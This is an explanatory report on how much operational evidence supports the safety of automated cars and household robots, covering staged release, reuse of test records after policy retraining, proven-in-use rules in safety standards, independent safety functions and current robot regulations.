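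The case shows that a regulator can reverse a stage quickly but may depend on the company for the facts. Liu and colleagues point out that companies disclose little about their test procedures, and propose that third parties test automated cars before large-scale deployment. They also cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in an automated car. Waymo expanded more gradually and had opened its service to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026.

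### Robots in factories and homes

Staged release is easier in factories because the employer controls who comes near the robot. For instance, BMW had Figure's robot practise outside production hours before it joined the line.

Home robots are released in less clearly divided stages. 1X, a robotics company, advertises "basic autonomy for early owners" of its humanoid NEO, with American deliveries starting in 2026. For complex tasks that the robot doesn't know, an employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times. Fortune (2026) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's trial and that it sometimes falls over. OODA Loop adds that 1X had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) still described reliable autonomy as the missing part.

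Starting with remote operators is sensible, and NEO's soft body and slow movements should reduce harm whoever controls it. But tasks done by remote operators don't count towards the policy's record, so 1X would have to log which tasks the policy did alone. Tau's pilot in San Francisco has a clear limit of 1,000 households, but this doesn't restrict how many tasks each robot does.

Home robots generally go on sale without a staged permit like California's. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* that existing policies for industrial robots and automated vehicles don't adequately cover the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world. Until they do, the maker will usually decide for itself when to begin the next stage.

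### People who never agreed to the test

A patient in a drug trial gives informed consent, but the buyer of a robot can't consent for everyone it might hurt. Guests, carers and visiting children may not know that the robot is still on trial. If it starts a fire in a block of flats, the neighbours are at risk too. Privacy is also a concern, since remote staff can see into a home through the robot's cameras.

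Some of these people can give meaningful consent. In steps 1 to 4 of the plan, every adult in the home would agree separately, and any of them could withdraw. The robot would stop when someone else came in. Parents would have to decide for their children in step 5, which is a reason to keep a supervisor in the home and to wait until the robot has a good record with adults. A notice at the door might help a guest avoid the robot, but coming in after reading it is weak evidence of consent for a carer who has to be there to work.

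Developers can't realistically ask every neighbour for consent. Society lets people impose small risks on others without their consent, for example by driving or cooking with gas, but it usually sets limits and requires compensation for harm. A public authority could do the same for robots by approving each stage of release and requiring insurance.

A more general objection, which is partly true, is that staging moves the test from the company to the public. Koopman and Wagner say their approach can allow earlier release because it requires less confidence at the start in exchange for closer monitoring. The maker also benefits from the data. According to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, people will partly control the first NEO robots remotely so that the AI can learn from a wide range of real homes. Early customers would be paying to help develop the robot.

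But releasing the robot to everyone at once would also test it on the public, and would expose many more people. Suppose the robot injures someone once in 1,000 tasks, each home gives its robot three tasks a day, and the maker needs three days to learn of an injury and stop the fleet. With 2,000 homes, about 18 more people would get hurt in those three days. With 20 homes, the expected number is 0.18.

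That comparison supports releasing robots in stages rather than all at once, but it doesn't justify starting with an untested robot. A maker should first do every useful test that puts no bystander at risk, such as dropping pans of cold water beside a dummy. It should also pay for any injuries and publish the results of each stage, including the bad ones, so that people in the next set of homes know what they are agreeing to.

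## Carrying evidence over to a retrained policy

Every clean task in a staged release is done by one version of the policy, and makers replace versions often. Suppose 200 homes each give the household robot three tasks a day, and its maker retrains the policy every month. Each version completes about 18,000 tasks, fewer than the 30,000 clean tasks needed to support a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000. To support a rate of at most 1 in a million before the next retraining, the maker would need about 33,000 homes.

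Pooling the records of earlier versions does not show that a new version is safe. After 11 months, the fleet has completed 198,000 tasks without harm, which would support a harm rate of at most 1 in 66,000 if the policy had never changed. But if the twelfth version harms someone once in 2,000 tasks, it will cause about nine harmful failures in its first month.

Discarding the old record every month also wastes evidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) points out that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do. The old record is therefore still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

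### What retraining can break

Retraining adjusts numbers that the policy uses in every task, so extra practice at folding towels could change how the robot holds a knife. Nobody can tell whether it has by reading the new numbers, whereas reviewers of a patch to ordinary software can usually see which lines changed and trace what depends on them.

He et al. illustrate one cause with a toy classifier trained separately on two sets of 110 examples. The first set covered ten kinds of ordinary case and one kind of exception, and the second covered one kind of ordinary case and ten kinds of exception. Compared with the first set, training on the second raised accuracy from 45% to 77% on the exceptions missing from the first, but reduced it from 92% to 71% on ordinary cases.

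They also measured robot policies that got worse after further training.

| Test | Task failures before | Task failures after | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots | 14.4% | 20.7% | 1,000 |
| LIBERO-10, ten simulated tasks for one arm | 2.9% | 4.2% | 1,500 |
| Real arm putting a banana on a plate | 11.2% | 18.1% | 50, weighted |

Only the RoboTwin difference is clearly too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers retrained only the part of the network that outputs movements and used replayed data for 10% of the training.

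These tests counted task failures, and a rise in harm would be much harder to detect. If retraining raised a robot's rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000, the robot would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without harming anyone.

The average success rate can also improve while new failures appear. In another RoboTwin comparison, a system that combined the old policy with a retrained one succeeded in 19 scenes where the old policy had failed, but failed in 8 where the old policy had succeeded. Despite the net gain of 11, the combined system could cause more harm, for example if one of the 8 new failures spilled boiling water on someone.

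### The two-version theorem

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a system. The assessor states φ, the confidence that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. As in the method for a single version, θ is the confidence that the old version meets its goal ε, and p is the limit in the claim. After a clean tasks on the old version and b on the new one, the confidence that the new version's rate is at most p is at least

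G / (G + S + W)

where

G = (θ + φ − 1) · (1 − ε)^(a+b)

S = (1 − θ) · (1 − p)^(a+b)

W = (1 − φ) · (1 − f)^a · (1 − p)^b

and f is the lowest failure rate that any version could have. Each term represents one possibility in the least favourable prior. In G, both versions exactly meet the goal. In S, both are just bad enough to break the claim. In W, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just breaks the claim. If θ and φ add up to 1 or less, the theorem guarantees no confidence at all.

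The table starts when the old version has just enough clean use to support its own claim at 95% confidence, with θ at 0.9. The cars must be no more deadly than human drivers, and the robot must not harm anyone in more than 1 task in 1,000.

| φ | New car version, after 69 million clean miles on the old one | New robot policy, after 830 clean tasks on the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
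| 0.99 | 19 million miles | 240 tasks |
| 0.95 | 73 million miles | 910 tasks |
| 0.9 | 117 million miles | 1,450 tasks |
| 0.8 | 177 million miles | 2,190 tasks |

When φ is 1, W disappears and every clean mile on the old version counts fully towards the new one. For cars, the study finds that a 1% doubt (φ = 0.99) adds 19 million miles, and it puts the case where φ is 0.8 at around 170 million miles.

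With φ at 0.8, the new version needs far more than the 69 million miles that an assessor who started afresh with 90% confidence in it would need. This is because the doubts add up: a 10% doubt about the old version and a 20% doubt about the change leave 70% confidence before any driving, and the old version's 69 million clean miles raise it only to 74%. The assessor who starts afresh can begin at 90%, and so need fewer miles, only with direct evidence that the new version meets the goal. In these examples, the old record helps more than a fresh 90% belief only if φ is above about 95%.

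Doubts also accumulate over a series of updates. If an assessor is 99% confident, for each of 12 monthly updates, that it made the robot no worse, this guarantees only 88% confidence that the last version is no worse than the first.

It is also risky to reuse the old version's probability distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old policy had a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of failing in half its tasks. With that prior, 100 clean tasks would practically rule out the bad case. But if the update improved the policy by reducing the failure rate in the bad case to 1 in 1,000 tasks, there would still be a 9% chance after 100 clean tasks that the new policy can fail.

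### When a long clean record counts against the new version

Under the theorem, more harm-free use of the old version makes the new one look safer only up to a point. The table uses the robot example with φ at 0.99 and a floor close to zero.

| Clean tasks on the old version | Guaranteed confidence in the new version before its own trials | New clean tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 94% | 240 |
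| 5,000 | 98% | none |
| 30,000 | 82% | 1,620 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 9,390 |

This happens because of W. A policy that harms someone once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 tasks without harm, so such a record strongly suggests that the old version was almost perfect. In the least favourable prior, the new version is worse exactly when the old one is almost perfect. Once the old version has completed about 15,000 tasks without harm, each further 1,000 adds about 110 to the number of harm-free tasks required of the new version, without limit.

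Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that φ applies however safe the old version was. Under this assumption, as the old version's record grows, the guaranteed confidence approaches the result for a single version, with φ in place of θ. After a long enough record for the old version, the new robot policy would need no trials if φ is 0.99, 830 clean tasks if φ is 0.9, and about 1,730 if φ is 0.8.

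This assumption is reasonable for a known improvement to a particular design, backed by an analysis of both versions. It isn't reasonable when the evidence is a belief that one development method usually produces safer systems than another, because the old system might have been an unusually good product of the weaker method. Retraining is often like the second case. If the old policy was unusually safe partly by luck, another training run may well produce a worse one, even if most runs are improvements.

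### Changing the setting instead of the policy

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged robot moves to a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated that 1,000 clean situations for a car in winter counted as about 120 in summer. The car's software stayed the same, and they leave software updates to future work, so their figure doesn't show how much evidence carries over to a retrained policy.

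Evidence transfers best from a harsher setting to a milder one. Salako and colleagues describe a test that includes dangerous kinds of demand more often than real use does, while keeping the situations within each kind the same. A clean record from a home where the owner often needs help out of a chair would be good evidence for a home where the owner rarely does, if each kind of task is as dangerous in one home as in the other.

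Assessors can misjudge which setting is harsher. Littlewood and colleagues cite the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, as a case in which the belief that the new conditions were no worse proved wrong. If a maker changes both the setting and the policy, the doubts about each can add up. With 90% confidence about the new homes and 95% about the retraining, the combined φ could be as low as 85%.

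### Counting after a repair

An update often follows a harmful failure, and the maker will say it has fixed the cause. Littlewood and Wright advise assessors to keep the failure in the count. To meet a limit of 1 harmful failure in 1,000 tasks, a robot needs about 3,000 tasks with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. If the failure came on task 500, the repaired robot would need 4,240 more tasks without a failure, compared with 3,000 if the count restarted. If it came on task 2,900, the robot would need 1,840 more.

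They give no credit for the repair, because one fault can account for a large or a tiny share of all failures and nobody knows which. They prefer a stricter rule that sets a target probability of completing a stated amount of future use without failure. For the reactor software, a target of about 99% for the next 46 demands also required 4,602 failure-free demands at first. One failure raised the total number of demands to 9,229, so the repaired software always needed a longer test than the original, even if the failure came on the last demand.

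Littlewood and Wright admit that neither rule allows for a repair that makes the software much worse. This is a greater worry with retraining, because the change isn't confined to the fault. A cautious assessor could require the repaired version to complete at least 3,000 tasks without a failure, and more if needed to bring the total across both versions to 4,740. The robot that failed on task 2,900 would then need 3,000 more.

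### Where confidence in an update could come from

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had assigned a value to φ. For a bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since a fix is more likely to help than to harm. That is too low to be useful here, because after 830 clean tasks on the old version, a φ of 0.5 would require about 3,700 clean tasks on the new one, more than the 3,000 required under the zero-failure rule.

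A history of successful updates helps little. If none of a maker's last 20 updates made its robot worse, the zero-failure rule supports a φ of only 86%. Supporting 99% would take about 300 updates, or 25 years of monthly retraining, and the maker would have to know that none of them had increased the rate of harm.

A falling rate of interventions is weak evidence too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that the rate can fall overall even though some updates make the system worse, so the trend doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. People supervising a better system may also become less attentive and intervene less often when they should.

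Testers can reuse much of the old policy's record if they find out where the new policy behaves differently. Suppose the old policy caused no harm in 30,000 logged tasks, and the maker feeds the recorded camera images to the new policy. If the new policy's chosen movements match the old ones in all but 300 tasks, testers can recreate those 300 with the real robot, using a dummy in place of anyone at risk. If all 300 end safely, the new policy in effect has a clean record on all 30,000 tasks, with only 1% as many real trials.

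How much testing replay saves depends on how closely the retrained policy's movements must match the logged ones. A retrained policy will choose slightly different movements in almost every situation, and a small change in grip can decide whether a glass slips. The log also has no record of what the robot would have seen after its first different movement. And if developers keep retraining until a version passes on the same logs, those logs are no longer a fair sample of future use. Replay is an established tool for automated cars, but robot researchers don't appear to have tested it as a way to put an upper limit on the estimated rate of harm.

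Running the new policy alongside the old one would test it on new scenes. Both policies receive the same images, but only the old one moves the robot, so the test adds almost no risk. As with replay, after the policies first disagree, the test can't show what would have happened if the new one had been in control. There seems to be no published robot trial of this approach for rare harm either.

Researchers have run paired trials on real robots. He and colleagues ran their policies on the same physical scenes, and the Toyota team gave each policy the same starting arrangements. If the new version causes no harm in n paired scenes where the old one caused none, its harm rate is at most the old rate plus 3/n. With fifty pairs, the harm rate could still have risen by up to 6 percentage points. Paired trials are therefore better at detecting a rise in ordinary failures, such as dropped cups,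 than a rise in harm, though more ordinary failures may be an early sign of danger.

Developers can also limit how far a policy's behaviour changes, for example by penalising large departures during training. For two simulated robots, He and colleagues added a training term that anchored the policy to demonstrated behaviour. But a limit on the average change still allows a large change in a rare scene, and the RoboTwin result shows that restricting which part of the network changes isn't enough.

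Keeping the old policy in use gives a firmer limit. He and colleagues used their risk score to choose which of the two policies handled each scene. On RoboTwin, the policy retrained on random scenes failed 20.7% of the time on its own. When the score assigned it only 124 of the 1,000 scenes, the combined system failed 14.1% of the time, slightly less than the old policy's 14.4%. On the real arm, the same method reduced the estimated failure rate of a similarly retrained policy from 18.1% to 8.5%, though this result is imprecise because it comes from 50 weighted trials.

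The old record still applies to the scenes that the old policy handles. If the new policy handles 12.4% of tasks, keeping the added harm below 1 in 10,000 tasks overall requires about 3,700 tasks without harm on the new policy's scenes, instead of 30,000. Those scenes are likely to be the most dangerous, however, because the gate sends scenes to the new policy based on their risk. The gate also needs information that a home robot may lack. In the RoboTwin test, the simulator gave it the exact state of the scene.

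A fixed safety function, such as a force limit, can support a high φ for the harms it controls, and engineers can test it on a real robot. But a retrained policy may rely on it more often than the old one did.

The argument is stronger when the maker adds a safety function and leaves the policy unchanged. Salako and colleagues explain that if an independent monitor works as intended, it can only remove failures, so the new version's failures are a subset of the old one's. A maker that learns of a fire hazard could add a check that stops the robot from putting cloth near a heater, and postpone retraining. Some doubt would remain, because a badly timed stop could leave the cloth on the heater.

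## What safety standards accept as proven in use

When a product changes, engineers rarely calculate what fraction of its old record still counts. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assessors often either reuse all of the old evidence or discard it. Safety standards have rules for when an engineer may rely on past operation, and a component that meets those rules is called "proven in use".

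The rules belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with parts of a machine that must work correctly to prevent harm. Each of these parts, such as a robot's emergency stop or a scanner that slows the arm when somebody comes close, provides a safety function. Designers estimate how severe the harm could be and how often people are exposed to it, then assign the function a level that limits how often it may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. If an emergency stop triggers for no reason, that normally counts as a safe failure.

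### Integrity levels and performance levels

IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Robot standards more often refer to ISO 13849, a machinery standard with five performance levels, PL a to PL e. For functions that act often or continuously, both standards limit dangerous failures per hour.

| Dangerous failures must be rarer than | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
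|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | no level | PL a |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 1 in 330,000 hours | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 1 in 1 million hours | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 1 in 10 million hours | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 1 in 100 million hours | SIL 4 | no level |

Industrial robots usually need performance level d (PL d) for the functions that protect people. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, 1,000 robots running without pause would have almost nine dangerous failures a year. Most of these might hurt nobody, because a failure can hurt someone only if the robot endangers them before anyone repairs the fault.

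For hardware, engineers calculate these rates from data on the parts, such as how many operations a switch survives. They seldom establish the rates by running robots and counting failures. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for the whole safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share. The standard recommends software development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the software's reliability to assessors.

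### What IEC 61508 asks of a past record

Proven in use is an alternative route for components whose makers didn't follow those methods. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) gives the standard's definition as a demonstration that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough that every safety function using the component reaches its required level. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design or software, so every copy of the product has it.

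Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces the IEC's summary of the conditions for a proven-in-use claim. The earlier use must be the same as the planned use or sufficiently close to it. If the two differ, engineers must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are still unlikely enough. The claimed failure rate needs a sound statistical basis and adequate failure records. Assessors must also consider how complex and novel the component is and how severe a failure would be. A successful claim covers only systematic faults, so engineers must still calculate the rate of random hardware failures.

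The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum that a user must have, including records of each device's running hours and firmware revisions, and a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. The association describes the requirements as "very demanding".

An annex to the IEC (2000) standard lets engineers add up software's operating hours from several sites, but only if the sites ran the identical version, had similar operating profiles and had effective systems for reporting failures. The annex then applies the zero-failure rule, which requires about 3/λ hours without a failure for 95% confidence, where λ is the limit on dangerous failures per hour.

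| Level | Clean hours in the IEC annex | Clean hours in Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 3 billion | 300 million |

The columns differ by a factor of ten because each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The annex uses the strictest rate in the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the most lenient. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests a reason for the stricter choice. A component is one part of a safety function, so it might be allowed only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole function.

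Other standards accept much less evidence. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a European railway standard that recommends 1 million hours of operation, at least two years' experience and careful documentation for SIL 3 and SIL 4. By the zero-failure rule, 1 million hours without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 330,000 hours, which is only enough for SIL 1. The rest of the confidence needed for SIL 3 or SIL 4 has to come from the analysis and documentation.

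The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification on reusing software, covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. In 2027, the specification's stability date, the IEC committee will decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

### The rule for cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets out its own version of proven in use in clause 14 of part 8 (ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018)). Its safety levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a component with a suitable record can skip the standard's normal development process only in exceptional cases. The record may come from other car models or from another industry. It must show fewer than one incident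 in a billion hours for ASIL D and fewer than one in 100 million hours for ASIL C.

Analog Devices explains that the car standard requires only 70% confidence. The number of clean hours is therefore

−ln(1 − 0.7) / λ ≈ 1.2 / λ

or 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D and 120 million for ASIL C. At 95% confidence, ASIL D would need 3 billion hours. A component exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing the car industry's test, compared with 5% under the IEC rule. The low confidence level is less generous than it sounds, because the limit is so strict. The same 1.2 billion hours would support a rate of at most 1 in 400 million hours at 95% confidence, which is within the range for SIL 4.

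A mass-produced part can accumulate this many hours within a few years. If a million cars contain the same part and each runs for an hour a day, the part reaches 1.2 billion hours in about 3.3 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop would need about 137 years.

### How a learned policy compares

A popular household robot could log enough hours to qualify, so the number of hours may not be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose each robot works for an hour a day and its maker retrains the policy every month. Providing enough clean hours for SIL 1 before the next retraining would take 10,000 homes by Ladkin and Littlewood's count and 100,000 by the IEC annex's. No humanoid has logged enough hours by either count yet. Digit's 65,000 hours across all sites are about a fifth of the lower requirement, even if they all came from one version.

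Retraining makes the "identical version" condition much harder to meet. Schäbe and Braband say that assessors should usually treat a component as a different one even after a bug fix. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers must revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining. Each new version of the robot policy would therefore start again with no operating hours as evidence.

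A maker could freeze the policy instead. A year of operation in 10,000 homes would yield 3.65 million hours, enough for SIL 1 even by the IEC annex's count. But if the robot showed a dangerous behavior in the third month, the maker would have to give up the record to fix it. The maker should do so, which means a policy with serious undiscovered faults is unlikely to become proven in use.

The requirement that future use be similar to past use conflicts with the purpose of a general-purpose robot. Ladkin and Littlewood argue for a stricter condition than the standard's. They say future inputs must follow the same distribution as past inputs, because a single new input can matter. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old records but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software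 will fail there despite its clean history. They also describe software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had been sure it didn't depend on satellite navigation.

People can also change how they use a machine as they get to know it. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. On rough assumptions, they estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours before the first accident, a sixth of the lower requirement for SIL 1. Owners of a household robot may similarly start with tidying and move on to riskier requests once they trust it.

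The records must also capture every failure. Analog Devices lists several problems with ordinary field records: users don't report failures with minor consequences, software glitches disappear before anyone can reproduce them, and some of the units counted may have been in storage. A robot policy can also cause harm without any error message or visible fault. If the maker learns of only a tenth of the harmful failures, 300,000 hours without a recorded failure support only an upper limit of 1 harmful failure per 10,000 hours, which is too high for SIL 1.

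There is also some disagreement about whether the statistics apply to this kind of program. Ladkin and Littlewood require software to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, regardless of what it did earlier. They allow some memory, provided that the software regularly returns to a known starting state. A policy that remembers a home and its owner's earlier requests may never return to one, and some policies choose their movements partly at random. Schäbe and Braband are more permissive and would treat random numbers inside a program like random influences from outside. The IEC specification warns that hidden internal states can affect software and that proven in use may be difficult to show when inputs are analogue. A robot's force sensors measure continuously varying quantities, so their readings are at least close to analogue inputs.

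A policy for a general-purpose robot therefore does not meet the requirements for identical versions, similar use and complete failure records, at least while it is regularly retrained and accepts any request. A frozen policy that moved one kind of container around one kind of warehouse would have a better chance of meeting them, because its use would be stable and most of its dangerous failures would be easy to notice.

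### Relying on the safety function instead

Designers usually avoid the problem by not relying on the policy for safety. They assume that it may command anything, and they use a separate safety function to prevent harm. Morikawa and Matsubara describe five ways to fit learned components into functional safety standards, including proven in use, but they call a separate monitor one of the most popular safety measures. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor must meet the integrity level that the component would have needed.

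To establish that two parts are independent, engineers have to look for any fault that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, and for ways one part's failure could spread to the other. A force limit that relied on the policy's own estimate of contact force would not be independent of the policy. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) calls for a similar separation in warehouses. For automated cars, Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which a checker can reject a planned movement and hand control to a simpler fallback system.

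Let c be the rate at which the policy gives dangerous commands, and q the probability that the safety function fails to stop one. The rate of dangerous movements is

c × q

If the policy gives one dangerous command per 100 hours and the safety function fails once per 1,000 demands, the robot makes one dangerous movement per 100,000 hours. Even if every such movement injured someone, the hourly injury rate would be slightly lower than the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses among American private-sector workers.

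The split also makes the claim easier to test. Showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours directly takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous movement. With the split, if testers allow a 2.5% chance of error for each factor, they need about 370 hours without a dangerous command from the policy and 3,700 staged demands without a failure of the safety function. If the policy gives some dangerous commands, estimating their rate takes longer, but events that occur every few hundred hours are still common enough to count. The staged demands have to resemble the dangerous commands that the policy actually gives.

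The calculation holds only if q is the same when the policy goes wrong as it is at other times. Suppose a child crouching under a table confuses the policy and is also out of the scanner's view. If one dangerous command in ten happens in a situation like this, the function misses at least one in ten, even if it works perfectly in open space, and dangerous movements occur about once in 1,000 hours.

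A performance level doesn't measure this kind of miss. At the PL d limit, the hardware fails dangerously once in a million hours. If nobody notices the fault, the policy will probably issue a dangerous command within a few hundred hours, so hardware faults add about 1 dangerous movement in a million hours. A function that misses 1 demand in 1,000 allows ten times as many, even leaving out the child under the table. A scanner at ankle height could meet PL d and still never detect a hand on the worktop, because the level describes only how reliably the scanner monitors the area at ankle height.

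The rate of dangerous movements also depends on how often the policy gives dangerous commands, even though the designers make no claim about that. If a retrained policy gives a dangerous command every hour instead of every 100 hours, the rate of dangerous movements rises to 1 in 1,000 hours, even with the same safety function. A maker should therefore log how often the safety function has to act, and treat a sharp rise after an update as a reason to withdraw it.

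This design has the advantage that the safety function can stay the same while the policy changes. The function's clean hours could then accumulate over many versions of the policy, and the function itself might become proven in use. An assessor would still have to check that newer policies don't put the function in situations absent from the old record.

### Hazards that a safety function cannot detect

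Safety functions measure simple quantities such as force, speed and distance. Many household hazards don't show up in any of them.

A robot can cause harm while staying within every limit, in which case its safety function does not act. It may leave a stove on and walk away at a permitted speed, with nobody nearby. It may pour bleach into a drinking cup with the same movements it uses to pour water. It may lift a heavy pot slowly and smoothly onto a high shelf, and the pot may fall on someone the next day.

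These harms add to the ones that slip past the safety function. If u is the rate of harm that the function can't detect, and every dangerous movement causes harm, the total rate is

c × q + u

Suppose u is 1 in 10,000 hours and c × q is 1 in 100,000 hours. The robot then harms someone about once in 9,100 hours, or about 40 people a year across 1,000 homes that each use it for an hour a day. A safety function ten times as good would reduce the total only to 1 in 9,900 hours. Showing that u itself is below 1 in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without harm, which is the same test that the safety function was supposed to make unnecessary.

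Designers can arrange for simple devices to control some of these hazards. A stove with an automatic cut-off turns off even if the robot leaves it on. A robot can measure the weight in its gripper and the height of its arm, so a simple function could stop it from lifting more than 2 kg above shoulder height. That would cover the heaviest pots, but the function couldn't detect whether a lighter one was hanging over the edge of the shelf.

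Bleach is harder, because a device would have to recognise what is in the container. A locked cupboard is the simplest solution. A learned detector that reads labels could also help, but its maker would need evidence about how often it fails. If the detector catches the bleach in 37 staged trials out of 37, it misses at most 1 case in 10, at 97.5% confidence. To show that bleach poisonings occur at most once in 100,000 hours, the maker would then need about 37,000 hours in which the policy never tries to pour bleach into a cup, instead of 300,000 hours without a poisoning. The trials would have to include the hard-to-recognise containers that people have at home, such as an old lemonade bottle with bleach in it.

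Stopping can be dangerous. A protective stop may leave a robot holding a pan over a flame, and a two-legged robot that cuts its power will fall over. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* similarly criticises the car standard for assuming that a vehicle becomes safe when a faulty function switches off. An automated car on a motorway has to keep driving until it can stop somewhere safe.

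### Robot standards and machinery law

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. None of the documents below specifies how many hours a robot policy must run without incident.

| Document | What it covers | Status | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 | Failure rates for safety functions |
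| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants in homes | Published in 2014, with a revision drafted since for service robots generally | Failure rates for safety functions |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Working draft in 2025 | None fixed at that stage |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions | Guidance published in 2024, with a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in draft in 2025 | No required rate |
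| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | Third edition published in 2023 | Measures of safety performance that the maker chooses and monitors |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No required rate or length of trial |

ISO 10218 is the most detailed of these for robots that touch people. The 2025 edition includes limits on the force and pressure of contact, which were previously in a separate document. The limits are based on pain tests with healthy adults, so they may be too high for some people in a home. ISO 13482 fits household robots better, but its 2014 text predates robots that accept any spoken request. ISO 25785-1 covers balance in industrial settings, so it would leave most of a home humanoid's hazards to other standards.

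ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how they relate to a safety function. One category covers AI that isn't part of the function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act. A robot policy behind a force limit fits this description well. Under this category, the policy at least counts as relevant to safety, but the report is guidance, so a maker can't be certified against it as it could against a standard with requirements.

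UL 4600 comes closest to covering the whole robot's record. It requires a safety case, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that it encourages evidence from operation, as IEC 61508 does. It doesn't set a target rate, so the maker has to choose one and defend it. This is flexible enough for a general-purpose robot, but two makers could satisfy the standard with very different amounts of evidence.

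The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an outside body to assess safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as systems of this kind built into a machine to provide a safety function. A maker can avoid that requirement by keeping machine learning out of its safety functions, which gives it another reason not to claim that the robot's learned policy makes it safe. It is less clear how the rule applies to a learned safety component that no longer changes after training.

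The regulation also requires makers to log each version of safety software installed after sale and to keep the record for five years after the upload. The log would help an assessor match operating hours to software versions, but it may not have to cover a policy that isn't safety software. The regulation excludes household appliances already covered by certain other EU product laws, so a home robot, such as a humanoid that cooks and cleans, may be exempt if the authorities classify it as one of those appliances.
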